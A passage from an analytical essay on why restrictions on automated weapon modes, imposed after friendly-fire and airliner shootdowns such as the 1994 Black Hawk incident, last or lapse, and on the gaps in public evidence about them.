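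Physical changes to equipment keep working after people forget the accident. White stripes on a helicopter's rotor blades help even a pilot who has never heard of the 1994 shootdown, as long as no one paints over them. Software restrictions are less durable. A code change could restore Brimstone's ability to find its own targets, and Gettysburg's automatic check against firing on friendly aircraft stopped protecting them when the IFF data became unreliable.

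A restriction would probably last longest if it combined a physical or software barrier with regular reports to someone who benefits from keeping the restriction. None of the eight cases clearly had both.

### What the evidence leaves out

Eight accidents are too few to tell the explanations apart, particularly when several possible causes occur together. The F/A-18 case involved a second accident, an American victim, a fading missile threat and a powerful service with its own pilots to protect. Any one of these might have been enough to produce the Air Force's rule.

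Secrecy hides the settings that matter most. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Iranian crew that shot down an airliner in 2020 was using manual or automatic mode. They had the same difficulty with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Without knowing the mode, nobody can tell whether a ban on automatic fire would have saved either airliner. Both European Command assessments after the Black Hawk shootdown are classified, as are the full reports on Patriot.

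Near misses would provide many more cases, but few become public. The helicopter crews' complaints about radar locks became widely known only because 26 people later died. Outsiders have no count of such incidents, so they could not tell if a restriction cut them by half.

Restrictions that work leave few records. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode, but no public study records how often they obeyed. If a captain keeps a Phalanx gun in manual for a whole deployment and hits nobody, there is no inquiry. Perrow, Sagan and Snook all built their theories on accidents or near-accidents, so they had less chance to observe rules that people followed without incident.

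There is also a bias in the other direction, because armed forces announce corrective action after an accident but seldom announce dropping it. A restriction can therefore seem to be in force long after crews have stopped following it. Even the Air Force's rule may have lapsed since Hawley described it in January 2017.
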